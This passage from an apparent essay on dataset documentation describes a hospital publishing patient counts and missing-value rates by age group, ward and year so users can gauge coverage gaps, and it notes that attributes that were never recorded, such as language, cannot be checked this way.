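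A hospital could do something similar by publishing the number of patients and the share of missing values for each age group, ward and year. The head of the geriatric ward could then enter "over 80" and a margin of 2 points, and learn that the dataset is about 665 patients short. This would work only for characteristics the hospital had recorded. A consumer who wanted to test a model on patients who don't speak English might find no column for language, and would have to ask the curator whether anyone had recorded it.
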